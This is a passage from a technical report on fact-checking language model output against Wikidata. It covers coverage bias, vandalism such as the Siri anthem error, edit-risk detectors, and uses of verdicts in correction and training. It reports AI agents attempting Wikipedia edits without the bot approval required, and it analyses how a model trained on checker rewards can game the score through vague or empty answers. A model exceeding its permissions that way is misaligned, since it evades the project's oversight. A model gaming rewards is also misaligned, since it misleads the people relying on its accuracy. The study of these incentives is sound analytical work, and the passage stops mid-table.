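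Wikidata also has entries for far more men than women. Ghosh and colleagues give a ratio of about 0.2 women for each man, which would make women about 17% of the two groups combined. They take the figure from *Exploring Wikipedia gender diversity over time* (2025) by Yunus, Chen and Demartini. Judging by its title, that work is mainly about Wikipedia, so the ratio may describe people with a Wikipedia article better than it describes everyone in Wikidata.

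Only about 22% of the people in GPTKB have a recorded gender, and among them there are 1.16 women for each man. Ghosh and colleagues read this ratio as a sign that OpenAI deliberately reduced gender bias in GPT-4.1. They may be right, but if the model tends to mention gender when someone is a woman in a mostly male field, it could produce this ratio even if it has information about more men than women.

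To find out whether a checker covers women less well than men, a team needs to measure what share of the women its chatbot mentions have an entry in the knowledge base, and compare that with the share for men. A ratio of one woman to five men in the base does not by itself show worse coverage, because past societies gave women fewer chances to hold the offices and win the prizes that lead to an entry, and a chatbot's answers may reflect the same history.

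Coverage can also differ by region, though good figures for Wikidata are scarce. In GPTKB, a knowledge base built from GPT-4.1's output, 31.5% of recorded nationalities are American and 3.6% are Indian, although the two countries have about 4% and 18% of the world's population. If Wikidata has a similar skew, a checker's overall coverage will look good because the model mostly writes about countries that Wikidata covers well. Coverage could be much lower for a user in India who asks about local politicians.

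### Which sources and viewpoints fill the entries

An entry's contents depend on which institutions have published data that editors can easily import. In the sample by Amaral and colleagues, 78% of the English references concerned biology and scientific publications, 81% of the Dutch ones led to museums, art institutes and heritage or history centres, and 41% of the Japanese ones pointed to Wikipedia. The share of authoritative references was 95% in Dutch and 91% in English, but 55% in Spanish and 52% in Japanese.

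These figures describe the language of the source, not the nationality of the subject, but the two often correspond. An auditor tracing a verdict about a Japanese baseball player is more likely to end up on a Wikipedia page than one tracing a verdict about a Dutch painting. English does well partly because of items about genes and journal articles, so its 91% may be too high for biographies. Wikidata's sources come from a more diverse set of countries than Wikipedia's, according to a study that *RQSS* cites.

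Some kinds of fact also attract few editors in any language. In the test of GPT-4.1's facts about Shakespeare, Austen and Marx that showed many linking errors, Wikidata confirmed none of the nine statements about who influenced whom. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025), which reports the test, attributes this to gaps in Wikidata. Influence is harder to import than dates of birth and death because it is a matter of interpretation that few library catalogues record.

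Wikidata lets editors record conflicting statements side by side as long as each has a source, so a checker's verdict on a disputed claim can depend on who has edited the entry. Suppose two countries claim the same island. If the entry lists both with equal rank, a careful checker will treat both claims as unsettled. If editors from only one side have worked on the entry, the checker will support that side's claim, and its output won't show that the claim is disputed.

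### Errors that go uncaught

A checker most often misses errors about the people and places with the thinnest records. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot makes 1,000 claims about well-recorded people and 1,000 about poorly recorded ones, and 10% of each are false. Wikidata covers 40% of the claims about the first group and 10% of those about the second. If the checker refutes 90% of the false claims it can look up, it catches about 36 of the 100 false claims about well-recorded people and about 9 of the 100 about poorly recorded ones.

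| | Well recorded | Poorly recorded |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 100 | 100 |
| Claims the base covers | 400 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 36 | 9 |
| Errors missed | 64 | 91 |

The chatbot is equally accurate about both groups, but a manager who counts refuted claims will see 36 for the group Wikidata covers better and nine for the group it covers worse. The chatbot will seem four times as reliable about the second group, and a team that uses these counts to decide what to fix will work on the wrong problem.

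The real problem may well be worse than in the example, because Zhao and colleagues found that models from 2024 made more errors about subjects without a Wikipedia page. If 20% of the claims about the poorly recorded group were false, the checker would catch 18 errors and miss 182.

Dividing the refuted claims by the covered claims corrects the comparison, giving 9% for both groups in the example. This works only if the covered claims are typical of the rest. That is doubtful, because people with entries are usually better known than people without them. For a group with low coverage, a team can learn more by having people check a sample of the unsettled claims.

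### Who is wrong when model and base disagree

Suppose a model gives one birth year for a person and Wikidata gives another. Let m be the model's error rate on claims of this kind and k the error rate of the base. If their errors are independent, the model is wrong and the base right with probability m(1 − k), while the base is wrong and the model right with probability k(1 − m). Ignoring the rare cases where both are wrong,

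probability that the model is wrong = m(1 − k) ÷ (m(1 − k) + k(1 − m)).

| Error rate of the base | Model wrong 20% of the time | 5% | 2% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2% | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 15% | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A disagreement with the knowledge base is weaker evidence of a model's error when the model is more accurate. If the knowledge base is wrong 2% of the time, a disagreement is strong evidence against a model that errs on 20% of claims, but for a model that errs on 1%, it is more likely to reveal a mistake in the knowledge base.

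For small error rates, the formula is close to m ÷ (m + k). To be 90% sure that the model is wrong, a checker therefore needs a base with about one-ninth of the model's error rate. If the model errs on 1% of claims, the base can have roughly one error in 900 statements.

Models already reach such low error rates on famous subjects. A manual check in *GOFAI meets Generative AI* found that 99.6% of GPT-4.1's facts and 99.2% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's were correct. With m at 0.4% and k at 2%, the model would be wrong in only 16% of disagreements. On obscure subjects, m is probably much higher and a disagreement is stronger evidence that the model is wrong, but Wikidata often lacks those subjects.

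The value of k must also include the checker's own mistakes, such as looking up the wrong Elvis Presley, because a correct entry for the wrong person is as misleading as a false entry. In the same paper's lookup test, linking errors spoiled 24 of 62 comparisons, which gives a k of 39% before counting any mistakes by Wikidata's editors.

Checking a statement's source can make a disagreement much more informative. Suppose that statements whose reference clearly supports them are wrong only 0.5% of the time. For a model with an error rate of 1%, the probability that the model is wrong when it disagrees with such a statement rises from 33% to 67%. This is a good reason to run a tool like ProVe on the relevant statement before showing anyone a refuted claim, even if ProVe's verdicts on bad references are weak.

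Readers will take "refuted" to mean "false", so for a strong model the output should show the estimated probability next to the verdict, or at least the source. Wikidata's editors could also use the list of disagreements to find entries that need correcting.

### Errors that both share

The formula assumes that the model and the base make their mistakes independently, but they probably don't. Wikidata is free to copy, and Wikipedia draws on it for its information boxes, so Wikidata's mistakes can reach a model's training text by several routes.

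There is little direct evidence about particular models, because companies rarely publish their training data. GPTKB, a collection of claims generated by GPT-4.1, contains image file names, including more than 37,000 for logos and 32,000 for signatures. Ghosh and colleagues think the model probably memorised some of them from sources such as Wikipedia or Wikidata. This suggests that its training data included such pages, but doesn't show how many of their mistakes it learned.

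When the model and the knowledge base make the same mistake, the check marks a false claim as supported. Suppose the model is wrong about 5% of claims and the base about 2%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about 0.1% of claims. If they give the same wrong value in half of those cases, about one supported claim in 1,900 is false. If the model has instead learned half of the base's errors, both give the same wrong value for 1% of claims, and about one supported claim in 95 is false, roughly 20 times as many. The model and the base have the same error rates in both cases, so measuring those rates separately would not reveal the shared errors.

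A team could measure how often a language model repeats Wikidata's old mistakes, using the collection of deleted statements that Shenoy and colleagues published. After removing duplicates and format changes, the team could pick out dates of birth that editors later corrected and ask the model when those people were born. If the model gives the old wrong date much more often than other wrong dates, it probably learned that date from Wikidata or from the source of Wikidata's error. The model is likely to share mistakes that nobody has corrected yet at least as often.

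Outside evidence for a Wikidata statement may itself come from Wikidata. Adam and Kliegr demonstrate their method on the entry for the Czech president Václav Havel, which had 53 statements without a required reference. For one of them, about his Concordia Prize, the supporting text came from a horoscope website with a long list of his awards. The model correctly judged that the list includes the prize. But the site may well have copied the list from Wikidata, in which case it is not independent evidence. Their search excluded Wikipedia, but no simple filter can remove every site that reuses Wikidata.

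### AI-made edits

Errors from language models can also enter the knowledge base. An editor filling a gap in Wikidata might ask a chatbot for a politician's date of birth and enter the answer in good faith. If the date is wrong and a later model learns it from Wikidata, checking that model's claim against Wikidata will return "supported".

Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that a new Wikipedia guideline forbids text generated by language models in both new and existing articles. The earlier version banned only the use of AI to write whole articles from scratch. Editors may still have a model suggest improvements to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own.

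The guideline applies to articles in the English Wikipedia. Other language editions and Wikidata make their own rules, and Wikidata does not seem to have an equivalent rule for statements. Wikidata has also long relied on automated editing, and had more than 300 bots at the end of 2020. Most bots of that period copied data from a named database, so an editor could compare the result with the original. Editors can't make that comparison when a language model fills in a value from memory, because there is no original.

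A ban on machine-generated content would be harder to enforce on Wikidata than on Wikipedia. Editors can sometimes recognise a machine-written article by its style, but a date of birth looks the same whether a person or a model entered it. Requiring a source for every new statement would help more, although a model can invent a source or cite a page that another model wrote.

Until there is a reliable way to detect edits that contain chatbot output, a checker can use the revision history to see when a statement was added. A date of birth entered in 2016 cannot have come from a chatbot like ChatGPT, because none existed then. A statement added in 2026 without a reference could have, so the checker should show readers the date of the edit.

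## Vandalism and deliberate false edits

Some of Wikidata's false statements were added deliberately. Anyone can edit most entries, even without an account, and the software accepts any value that fits its format. *Vandalism Detection in Crowdsourced Knowledge Bases* (Heindorf, 2019) gives examples from Barack Obama's entry. One editor changed his type from "human" to "extraterrestrial life", and another changed his spouse from Michelle Obama to Peter Piper.

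Wikidata's product manager, Pintscher (2020), writes in *Wikipedia's not so little sister is finding its own way* that the project is not meant to force one truth, so its constraints flag possible problems but don't block edits.

### What a false edit can gain

An edit can reach far more people than those who open the entry, because search engines, voice assistants and Wikipedia articles reuse the data. A voice assistant usually gives a single answer, and Heindorf points out that users cannot easily double-check it. The motives he lists for vandals are mostly petty: boredom, attention, revenge, fun, and a wish to do damage.

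If AI developers made Wikidata the standard for checking their models, the reward for false edits would grow, because one edit could lead every checker that reads the entry to accept a false claim and reject the true one. Companies, campaigns and governments would then have a practical reason to make false edits.

This is a prediction, but search engines already create a similar incentive. *A Wikidata entry is not a Wikipedia article* (2026), by the consultancy Notabilias, describes a company founder who thought he was on Wikipedia because Google showed a panel about him. The panel came from a Wikidata item whose only source was his company's website. Notabilias doesn't suggest that the item was false, and it has an interest in telling such stories because it sells advice on getting into Wikipedia. But its claim that an agency can create an item for almost anyone in an afternoon is plausible.

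### The anthem of Bulgaria

In early October 2017, Apple's voice assistant Siri told iPhone users that the national anthem of Bulgaria was "Despacito", a pop hit by Luis Fonsi and Daddy Yankee. The real anthem is "Mila Rodino" ("Dear Motherland"). *Siri Thought 'Despacito' Was the National Anthem of Bulgaria* (Segarra, 2017) reports that a Reddit user saw the error on Facebook and tested it, and that Siri was giving the right answer again by the morning of 5 October.

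IBTimes UK's *Siri mistakenly said the national anthem of Bulgaria is 'Despacito'* reported at the time that the cause was unclear. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) attributes the answer to vandalism of Wikidata's entry for Bulgaria and gives the edit's revision number. Neither source gives how long the false value stayed in Wikidata, so it is hard to tell whether Wikidata's editors or Apple were slower to fix it.

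A checker that read the entry while the false value was there would have supported the claim that the anthem was "Despacito" and, since a country normally has one anthem, refuted the correct claim that it was "Mila Rodino". A rule that an anthem must be a song would not have caught the error, because "Despacito" is a song.

### Pranks, promotion and coordinated distortion

The "Despacito" edit was ordinary vandalism, a prank that anyone who knows Bulgaria would recognise. Promotion, in which a company or politician adds flattering facts or removes awkward ones, is harder to spot because each edit may be accurate and have a source. In coordinated distortion, several accounts add the same false or one-sided claims to many entries, so that the entries seem to confirm each other.

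Editors generally catch pranks fastest. *Study of vandalism survival times* (Cobb, 2009) found that half of the vandalism on the English Wikipedia disappeared within four minutes, but that some subtle forms lasted months or even years. Editors are probably slower to catch most promotion and coordinated distortion, because a plausible edit with a source doesn't prompt anyone to check it. Measurements of coordinated distortion in Wikidata are hard to find. AI agents could make such distortion easier. OpenAI's agents attempted edits on Wikipedia without the approval it requires for bots, according to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*.

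There is also little good data on how long false statements survive in Wikidata, and some measurements leave out edits that took a long time to revert. An analysis of Wikidata revert times, described in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Run analysis of revert time and number changes over time for wikidata*, omitted reverts that took more than 48 hours. Wikimedia Phabricator's *What is the efficiency of Automoderator in countering vandalism on wikis?* uses a working definition for Wikipedia that counts an edit as vandalism only if someone reverts it within 12 hours, which excludes any vandalism that lasts longer.

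The evidence on slower cases is indirect. Trokhymovych and colleagues report that vandalism of non-English text in Wikidata lasts more than twice as long as vandalism of English text. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* gives a median of 3.68 years to correct citations that Wikipedia's editors had added before a journal retracted the paper. These citations were not vandalism, but they show how long an error can last when the page looks normal.

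Much vandalism may never be reverted. In *Towards Vandalism Detection in Knowledge Bases* (2015), Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues examined the 24 million edits that people had made to Wikidata's items by November 2014. Editors had reverted 103,205 of them with the "rollback" tool, which is meant for vandalism and test edits, and another 64,820 by other means. A reviewer checked 1,000 edits from each group and judged 86% of the first and 62% of the second to be vandalism. At those rates, editors had caught about 129,000 cases.

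The reviewer also examined 1,000 of the remaining edits and found 11 cases of vandalism. Scaled up, this suggests about 260,000 missed cases, twice as many as editors caught. Because the estimate rests on only 11 cases, the true number could be anywhere from about 150,000 to 470,000. Later ordinary edits may have removed some of this vandalism. By 2017, the number of missed cases had risen to an estimated 800,000, according to *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* (2017).

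More than half of the vandalism in the 2015 study affected names and descriptions instead of statements. These edits can still mislead a checker, which uses names and descriptions to find the right entry.

### How editors look for false edits

Wikidata's editors can follow a feed of recent changes or put individual entries on a watchlist. They also use automatic reports of broken constraints. *Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata* (2017) gives the example of an entry that lists a cat as a person's spouse. Administrators can write filter rules that tag suspicious edits. They can also block users and protect pages, although Heindorf notes that policy does not allow either as a preventive measure.

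Wikidata receives about ten edits a second, or 864,000 a day, which is too many for people to read. Even if bots made nine-tenths of them, patrollers (volunteers who review recent changes) would still have about 86,000 human edits a day to check. The Wikimedia Foundation therefore introduced ORES in 2016, a scoring system that helps patrollers decide which edits to check first. ORES relies mainly on data about the edit and the editor, with a few simple signals from the content, such as whether the edit changes a date of birth.

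### Graph2Text

Trokhymovych and colleagues designed a successor that examines the content much more closely. Their method, Graph2Text, turns each change into text so that one language model can assess all of them. It works in four steps:

1. A program compares the entry before and after the edit and lists everything that the editor added, removed or changed.
2. It writes each change as text, replacing item and property numbers with their English names. The Bulgarian edit would become something like "change: Bulgaria, anthem", followed by the two songs.
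3. A multilingual version of BERT scores each change, and the program averages the scores.
4. A second model combines the average with data about the edit and the editor, such as the age of the account, and estimates the probability that someone will revert the edit.

The researchers used edits that people had made through Wikidata's website between September 2021 and September 2023, and kept the last three months for testing. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen bad edit a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect system would score 1. Graph2Text scored 0.924, so it ranked the bad edit higher in about 92 of every 100 pairs.

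The AUC does not show how much work is left for patrollers. If they started with the riskiest edits and wanted to find 99% of the vandalism, they would have to review 29% of all edits with Graph2Text, compared with 55% with ORES. At 86,000 edits a day, that is about 25,000 instead of 47,000. To find 90% of the vandalism, they would have to review only 9% of edits with Graph2Text. The last few bad edits take the most work to find because their scores are close to those of ordinary edits.

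All these figures depend on labelling edits as good or bad from past reverts, so a false statement that nobody noticed counts as good. Graph2Text can therefore score well on this test without detecting subtle falsehoods. The researchers also removed edits that were part of "edit wars", in which editors repeatedly revert each other. This makes the labels cleaner but removes many of the disputes in which interested parties might be fighting over a fact.

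To check the labels, an experienced editor reviewed 1,000 edits without relying on past reverts. The editor was unsure about 245 of them, and the researchers left those out. On the other 755, Graph2Text's AUC was 0.932, against 0.88 to 0.89 for ORES, which makes it more likely that the improvement is real. But plausible falsehoods are probably more common among the excluded edits.

Graph2Text also doesn't process changes to qualifiers or ranks, which is a serious gap for fact-checking. If someone changed the end date of Angela Merkel's chancellorship from 2021 to 2018, the change would not reach the language model. The data about the editor might still raise the score, but a vandal with an old account could well go undetected.

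Wikimedia has published live scores from a system of this kind for Wikidata edits since 15 July 2026, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add Wikidata RevertRisk predictions to mediawiki.page_revert_risk_prediction_change*. The model is probably Graph2Text or a closely related model. The page doesn't name Graph2Text, but it mentions a step that fetches property names, which Graph2Text needs. Anyone can read the scores, including the developers of a checker.

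### Bias against new and anonymous editors

A detector that uses data about the editor can penalise good edits because of who made them. In *Debiasing Vandalism Detection Models at Wikidata*, Heindorf, Scholten and colleagues (2019) compared the vandalism scores that earlier detectors gave to harmless edits. The most accurate detector, WDVD, scored anonymous users' good edits 311 times higher on average than those of registered users. For newcomers, the ratio was between 119 and 173, depending on the definition of newcomer. ORES, another detector, had a ratio of 133 for anonymous users.

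In one case, an anonymous user and a registered user each entered the same fact, that the German politician Guido Westerwelle had died in Cologne. WDVD gave the anonymous edit a vandalism score 900 times higher.

The detectors had picked up a real pattern. In the data used to develop them, 9% of anonymous edits were vandalism, compared with 0.03% of registered users' edits. But the other 91% of anonymous edits were fine. Wrong labels also caused part of the measured bias. When the researchers had a person relabel a sample, WDVD's ratio fell to 143, which is still very high. They then built a detector that ignored who had made the edit, and its ratio was 11.9.

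Human reviewers showed a similar bias. In a sample of 1,103 good edits, anonymous users had made only 126, but they had made 103 of the 145 that reviewers wrongly reverted. The researchers deliberately included many reverted edits, so these figures overstate how often reviewers revert good anonymous edits, but anonymous users were still affected by far more than their share of the mistakes. A detector trained on past reverts can learn this bias.

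Graph2Text is somewhat fairer than ORES. It flags anonymous users' edits 4.4 times as often as registered users' edits, compared with 5.7 times for ORES. These figures include bad edits as well as good ones, so they can't be compared with the 2019 ratios. A version that used only the content lowered the ratio to 2.1 but was less accurate, and Trokhymovych and colleagues chose the more accurate system.

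The bias affects fact-checking as well as the editors. Newcomers often leave when their edits are reverted, and Wikidata needs volunteers to fill its gaps. If a checker rejected every edit with a high risk score, it would lose many correct facts from new contributors. It is safer to use the score to decide which edits a person should review.

### Snapshots and waiting periods

A checker needs safeguards of its own, because it may read an entry before any editor has reviewed the latest change. The risk is greatest with live data. iMore's *Apple swaps Siri to web results when Trump prank whacks Wikipedia* describes an edit war of about two hours in which vandals kept replacing Donald Trump's picture on Wikipedia with an obscene one, and the picture Siri showed switched back and forth too.

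A dated snapshot prevents this, but it can preserve a false edit long after editors remove it. BuzzFeed News' *This Is Why Siri Has An Offensive Answer When You Ask It* reports that Siri gave some users a racist answer to "What is an Indian?" The answer apparently came from a stored copy of a Wikipedia edit made on 8 June 2017.

Snapshots make verdicts repeatable, but they don't protect against vandalism on their own, because they don't reduce the average time that a checker spends using false data. Suppose a false value stays in an entry for three hours. A snapshot taken once every 30 days has a 1 in 240 chance of including it, but if it does, the checker uses the false value for 720 hours. The average is three hours, the same as with live data.

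A waiting period protects against false edits that are quickly reverted. The checker uses a new value only after it has stood for, say, seven days, and keeps the previous one until then, so a false edit that editors revert within a week never affects a verdict. A team that uses a snapshot can wait a week after making the copy, then undo any edits in it that editors have since reverted.

However, true updates also arrive late. Suppose a town gets a new mayor, Peter Holm, on 5 June, and an editor updates Wikidata the same day. On 20 June, a vandal replaces Holm's name with a pop singer's for three hours. A chatbot correctly states that Holm is the mayor. The table shows the verdicts, with the wrong ones in bold.

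| When the checker runs | Live data | Seven-day wait | Snapshot of 1 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Supported | **Refuted** | **Refuted** |
| 15 June | Supported | Supported | **Refuted** |
| 20 June, during the vandalism | **Refuted** | Supported | **Refuted** |

The checker can avoid the wrong verdict on 8 June by returning "not settled" whenever a newer value is pending. But the vandalism on 20 June would then turn a correct "supported" into "not settled", and anyone could suspend a verdict by editing the entry. A suspended verdict is still better than a false refutation. If the checker uses the snapshot, it should at least state that its information about the mayor dates from 1 June.

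Whether a wait is worthwhile depends on how often the true value changes. If the town gets a new mayor every five years, a seven-day wait means an average of 34 hours of outdated data a year. If vandals strike once a year for three hours, the wait prevents only three hours of false data. A one-day wait would prevent the same three hours and cause only about five hours of outdated data a year. But if false edits typically lasted four days, the seven-day wait would prevent 96 hours of false data and clearly be worthwhile.

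A single waiting period for all of Wikidata therefore makes little sense. A person's date of birth never changes, so waiting a month does little harm beyond delaying corrections of honest mistakes. A day may be enough for statements about who holds an office. The wait should apply to deletions and changes of rank as well as new values, since removing a true statement can also change a verdict.

A waiting period does not help against a false statement that nobody notices, and it gives little protection against patient editors who make plausible changes and leave them alone. The checker therefore needs other evidence.

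### References, second sources and alerts

One option is to accept only statements with a reference. In the comments under Pintscher's essay, an editor notes that many Wikipedia editions already apply this rule when they import statements into their information boxes. About 73% of Wikidata's statements have a reference, so the rule would reduce a checker's coverage from, for example, 25% to about 18%, if references are equally common among the statements it uses.

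This requirement would stop many careless pranks but not the company founder's item, which cited his own website. Also, if a vandal changes only the value of a statement, the old source stays attached even though it doesn't support the new value. The checker therefore has to confirm that the source supports the current value and, for claims about a company or politician, that the source is independent of them.

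Another option is to rely on a Wikidata statement only when it matches a second, independent knowledge base. This rules out YAGO and DBpedia because of their ties to Wikidata and Wikipedia. A national library's catalogue or an official register is usually a better choice. These are easy to find through Wikidata, which had links to more than 4,000 outside databases and catalogues by 2020. But if the second source contains only half the facts that the checker can look up in Wikidata, coverage falls by half. A team may want to reserve this safeguard for claims that could do serious harm.

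Alerts reduce coverage less. The checker's audit records show which statements it uses most, so a program can watch those statements and notify someone when they change. Choosing statements by use makes more sense than choosing them by past vandalism. In the study of edits up to 2014, about 70% of vandalism cases were the only one in their entry's history, so watching previous targets would have missed most of them. Reviewing alerts takes staff time, and there will be false alarms because most changes are legitimate. Wikimedia's live risk scores can help prioritize the alerts, as long as someone also checks changes to qualifiers and ranks.

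If vandalism turns out to have caused an alert, the team can use the audit records to find every verdict that relied on the false value and run those checks again.

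## Using verdicts to correct, flag or train a model

When a claim fails the check, a team can show the verdict to the reader, send the claim to a person, choose another of the model's answers, replace the wrong value, or use the verdict as a reward in training. A false refutation, where the checker marks a true claim "refuted", does more harm in some of these uses than in others.

| Use | What a false refutation does | What the checker needs most |
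|---|---|---|
| Show the verdict | The reader sees a wrong warning but can open the entry | A source that the reader can follow |
| Send the claim to a person | A reviewer loses a few minutes | Few enough false alarms that reviewers keep paying attention |
| Choose among answers | A worse answer may win | Scores that put right answers above wrong ones |
| Replace the value | A true sentence becomes false | The right value for the right subject and date |
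| Reward the model | The model learns to avoid a true claim, and perhaps others like it | Few systematic errors, and no easy way to game the score |

In an earlier example, a chatbot made 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, and the checker refuted 18 of the false claims and six true ones. If a program replaced all 24 values with those in the knowledge base, it would correct at most 18 errors and could introduce as many as six new ones. With 18 corrected and six introduced, 88 errors would remain.

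A less precise checker would make the text worse. In the FactKG test, GPT-4.1-mini refuted 94% of the false claims and 30% of the true ones. At those rates, if it could look up 1,000 claims and 50 of them were false, it would correct at most 47 errors but overwrite 285 true claims. The text could end up with 288 errors instead of 50. Replacing values reduces errors only if more than half of the refutations are right, and the replacements have to be right too.

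### Sending claims to a person

A reviewer can tolerate many false refutations because the text doesn't change until the reviewer has looked at the evidence. In Garrido-Merchán and Puente's test, linking errors caused 24 of the 26 flags, and inspecting them was tiring but did no harm. A program that replaced values automatically might have credited *Hamlet* to someone who worked on the 1948 film.

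Reviewers who see 12 false alarms for every real error will probably start dismissing flags without reading them. A team can limit this by sending reviewers only refutations on functional (single-valued) properties, such as birthplace, or only claims that could do serious harm if false.

### Choosing among candidate answers

A model's first answer to a question may be wrong when its third is right. Salnikov, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs*, tested whether Wikidata can help a program pick the right one. Their method has four steps:

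1. The model writes many different answers to the same question.
2. For each answer, a program finds the shortest paths in Wikidata from the people and things in the question to that answer.
3. The program writes the paths out as text.
4. A small language model called MPNet, trained for the task, scores each answer using the question and the paths. The answer with the highest score wins.

In one example, the question is which Marvel film has Chadwick Boseman in the title role, and the model's first answer is *Daredevil*. The paths to the right answer, *Black Panther*, are simpler and clearer.

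The main test used Mintaka, a set of 20,000 questions with answers in Wikidata, but left out its yes/no and counting questions. The researchers also tried a larger ranking model, Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows how often the top answer was right. Each row uses the best version of MPNet with Wikidata.

| Model that wrote the answers | Original order | MPNet alone | MPNet with Wikidata | Qwen alone | Qwen with Wikidata |
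|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 24.0% | 36.6% | 39.0% | 41.4% | 39.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.6% | 50.9% | 51.5% | 51.0% | 50.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 51.7% | 51.6% | 52.7% | 52.2% | 51.6% |

T5-Large gained 15 points from reranking with Wikidata, but nearly 13 of them came from the ranking model alone. Wikidata added about one to two points to MPNet's results and made Qwen's slightly worse. The gain from reranking was much smaller for Mixtral, the strongest of the three models. All three are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which would probably gain even less.

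Mintaka also supplies the correct Wikidata entries for the names in each question. The program had to find the entries itself for MKQA, another set of questions. MPNet with Wikidata put the right answer first for 8.9% of the MKQA questions given to T5-Large, while the original order had it first for 9.3%. Salnikov and colleagues describe entity linking, the step that finds the entries, as a significant bottleneck.

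Reranking limits the damage from a checker's mistake because the program can only choose an answer the model has already proposed. For the same reason, it can't help when all the candidates are wrong.

### Showing or replacing a number

Google's DataGemma, released in 2024, uses Data Commons to look up the statistics in a model's answer. Data Commons is a Google project that combines public statistics from census bureaus, the United Nations and other bodies. It holds more than 250 billion data points, according to *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024). It has over 100,000 kinds of statistic for the United States, far fewer for other rich countries and fewer still for the rest of the world.

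The researchers took about 400 of a model's answers that contained statistics. A stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, added a question next to each number, such as what share of the world's energy came from renewables, and people corrected the questions that broke the instructions. The researchers then trained Google's Gemma models on these examples to write such questions themselves. When a trained model answers a user, a separate program picks out the statistic and the place in each question, fits them into a fixed query template and fetches the value from Data Commons.

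In this design, the user sees the retrieved value and its source beside the model's number. Google DeepMind's *Generate answers with real data* instead describes the model as recognising when to replace a number. The lookup is the same, but a mistake matters more if the model's number is removed. In one of the paper's examples, renewables provide 18.71% of the world's energy, and a footnote dates the figure to 2021. If the model had correctly given a higher share for 2023, replacing it with the 2021 figure would make the answer less accurate. A reader who saw both numbers and the date could work out why they differed.

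Google has since made Data Commons available to other companies' AI agents. *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* (Shah, 2025) announced a tool for this in September 2025, partly to reduce hallucinations. Developers first had to run the tool themselves, but Google has hosted a free version since February 2026, according to *Access public data insights faster* (Moscoe, 2026). Any agent that supports MCP can now request a statistic before it writes, without special training. Moscoe does not report how many errors this prevents.

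Retrieving facts before a model answers can make its answers much more factual. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Wikidata-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Alsayyed, Khelfa and Hawash asked a model 80 questions that each required combining several facts. Their main automatic judge rated 77.5% of the answers factual when the model could consult Wikidata and, if needed, Wikipedia, compared with 38.75% when it could not. But in a separate test, only 54 of 79 answers were faithful to the retrieved material, so checking the answers afterwards is still useful.

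To correct prose, a program also has to change the wrong fact without disturbing the rest of the sentence. *GraphEval* (Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) splits a model's summary of a text into triples and flags each one that an entailment model judges more likely than not to conflict with the text. A language model then corrects each flagged triple and puts the correction into the summary. The same steps could work with a knowledge base in place of the original text.

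Sansford and colleagues report that the method corrected most of the errors, but they used the same kind of detector to find the errors and to judge the corrections. A rewrite that passed the detector without fixing the error would therefore count as a success. Training a model with a checker carries the same risk on a larger scale.

### Using the check as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A fact-checker can supply part of the score.

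Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, trained two small models that reason in writing before they answer. Their checker used passages from Wikipedia. Studies that base such a reward on Wikidata's statements are hard to find. The total reward is the sum of three parts:

- **Format:** +1 for the required layout, −1 otherwise.
- **Answer:** +2 if it is correct, +1 if the model declines to answer, −1 if it is wrong.
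- **Facts:** the share of the facts in the model's reasoning that GPT-4o-mini finds supported by the passages, from 0 to 1.

The researchers tested the models on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. After training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's wrong answers fell from 234 to 173 and the number of questions it declined rose from 61 to 122, while its correct answers stayed at five. A larger version with 14 billion parameters improved slightly, from 11 correct answers to 16.

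The fact check seems to have contributed little to this. The table shows how the smaller model did after training with different rewards.

| Reward | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 74.0% | 24.0% |
| Format and facts | 80.7% | 17.3% |
| Format and answer | 60.7% | 37.3% |
| All three | 57.7% | 40.7% |
| All three, but −1 for declining | 78.7% | 20.3% |

Adding the fact check to the other two parts reduced wrong answers by only three percentage points, or nine questions. On a similar set of Chinese questions, the model answered 41.0% wrongly without the fact check and 58.3% with it. Ren and colleagues emphasise that the fact check improved the model's scores on reasoning tests, and it did so when combined with the format reward alone. But the credit for declining to answer did far more to reduce wrong answers.

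The arithmetic of the answer reward explains why. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1.

Declining to answer gets a reward of 1, so answering has a higher expected reward only when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is above two-thirds. If declining instead gets a reward of −1, answering is never the worse choice, even when the model has almost no idea. A model trained with that penalty declined more often at first and then went back to guessing.

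A false refutation does more damage in training than in a single answer. If the checker treats gaps in the knowledge base as refutations, and Marie Curie's entry omits her French citizenship, it will penalise the model every time it correctly says she was a French citizen. The model may then stop mentioning her French citizenship. It may also learn to leave out second citizenships in general, even for people whose entries are complete.

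### When only refuted claims carry a penalty

Suppose a team trains a chatbot by subtracting one point for each refuted claim and ignoring everything else. The table shows how many points different answers to "Tell me about this politician" would lose. The numbers are illustrative and assume the checker refutes 90% of the false claims it can look up.

| What the chatbot writes | False claims | Share of claims the base covers | Expected penalty |
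|---|---|---|---|
| Ten precise claims about offices and dates | 1 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Five precise claims of the same kind | 0.5 | 40% | 0.18 |
| Ten claims about obscure colleagues | 3 | 5% | 0.14 |
| Ten vague remarks about a long and influential career | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | – | 0 |

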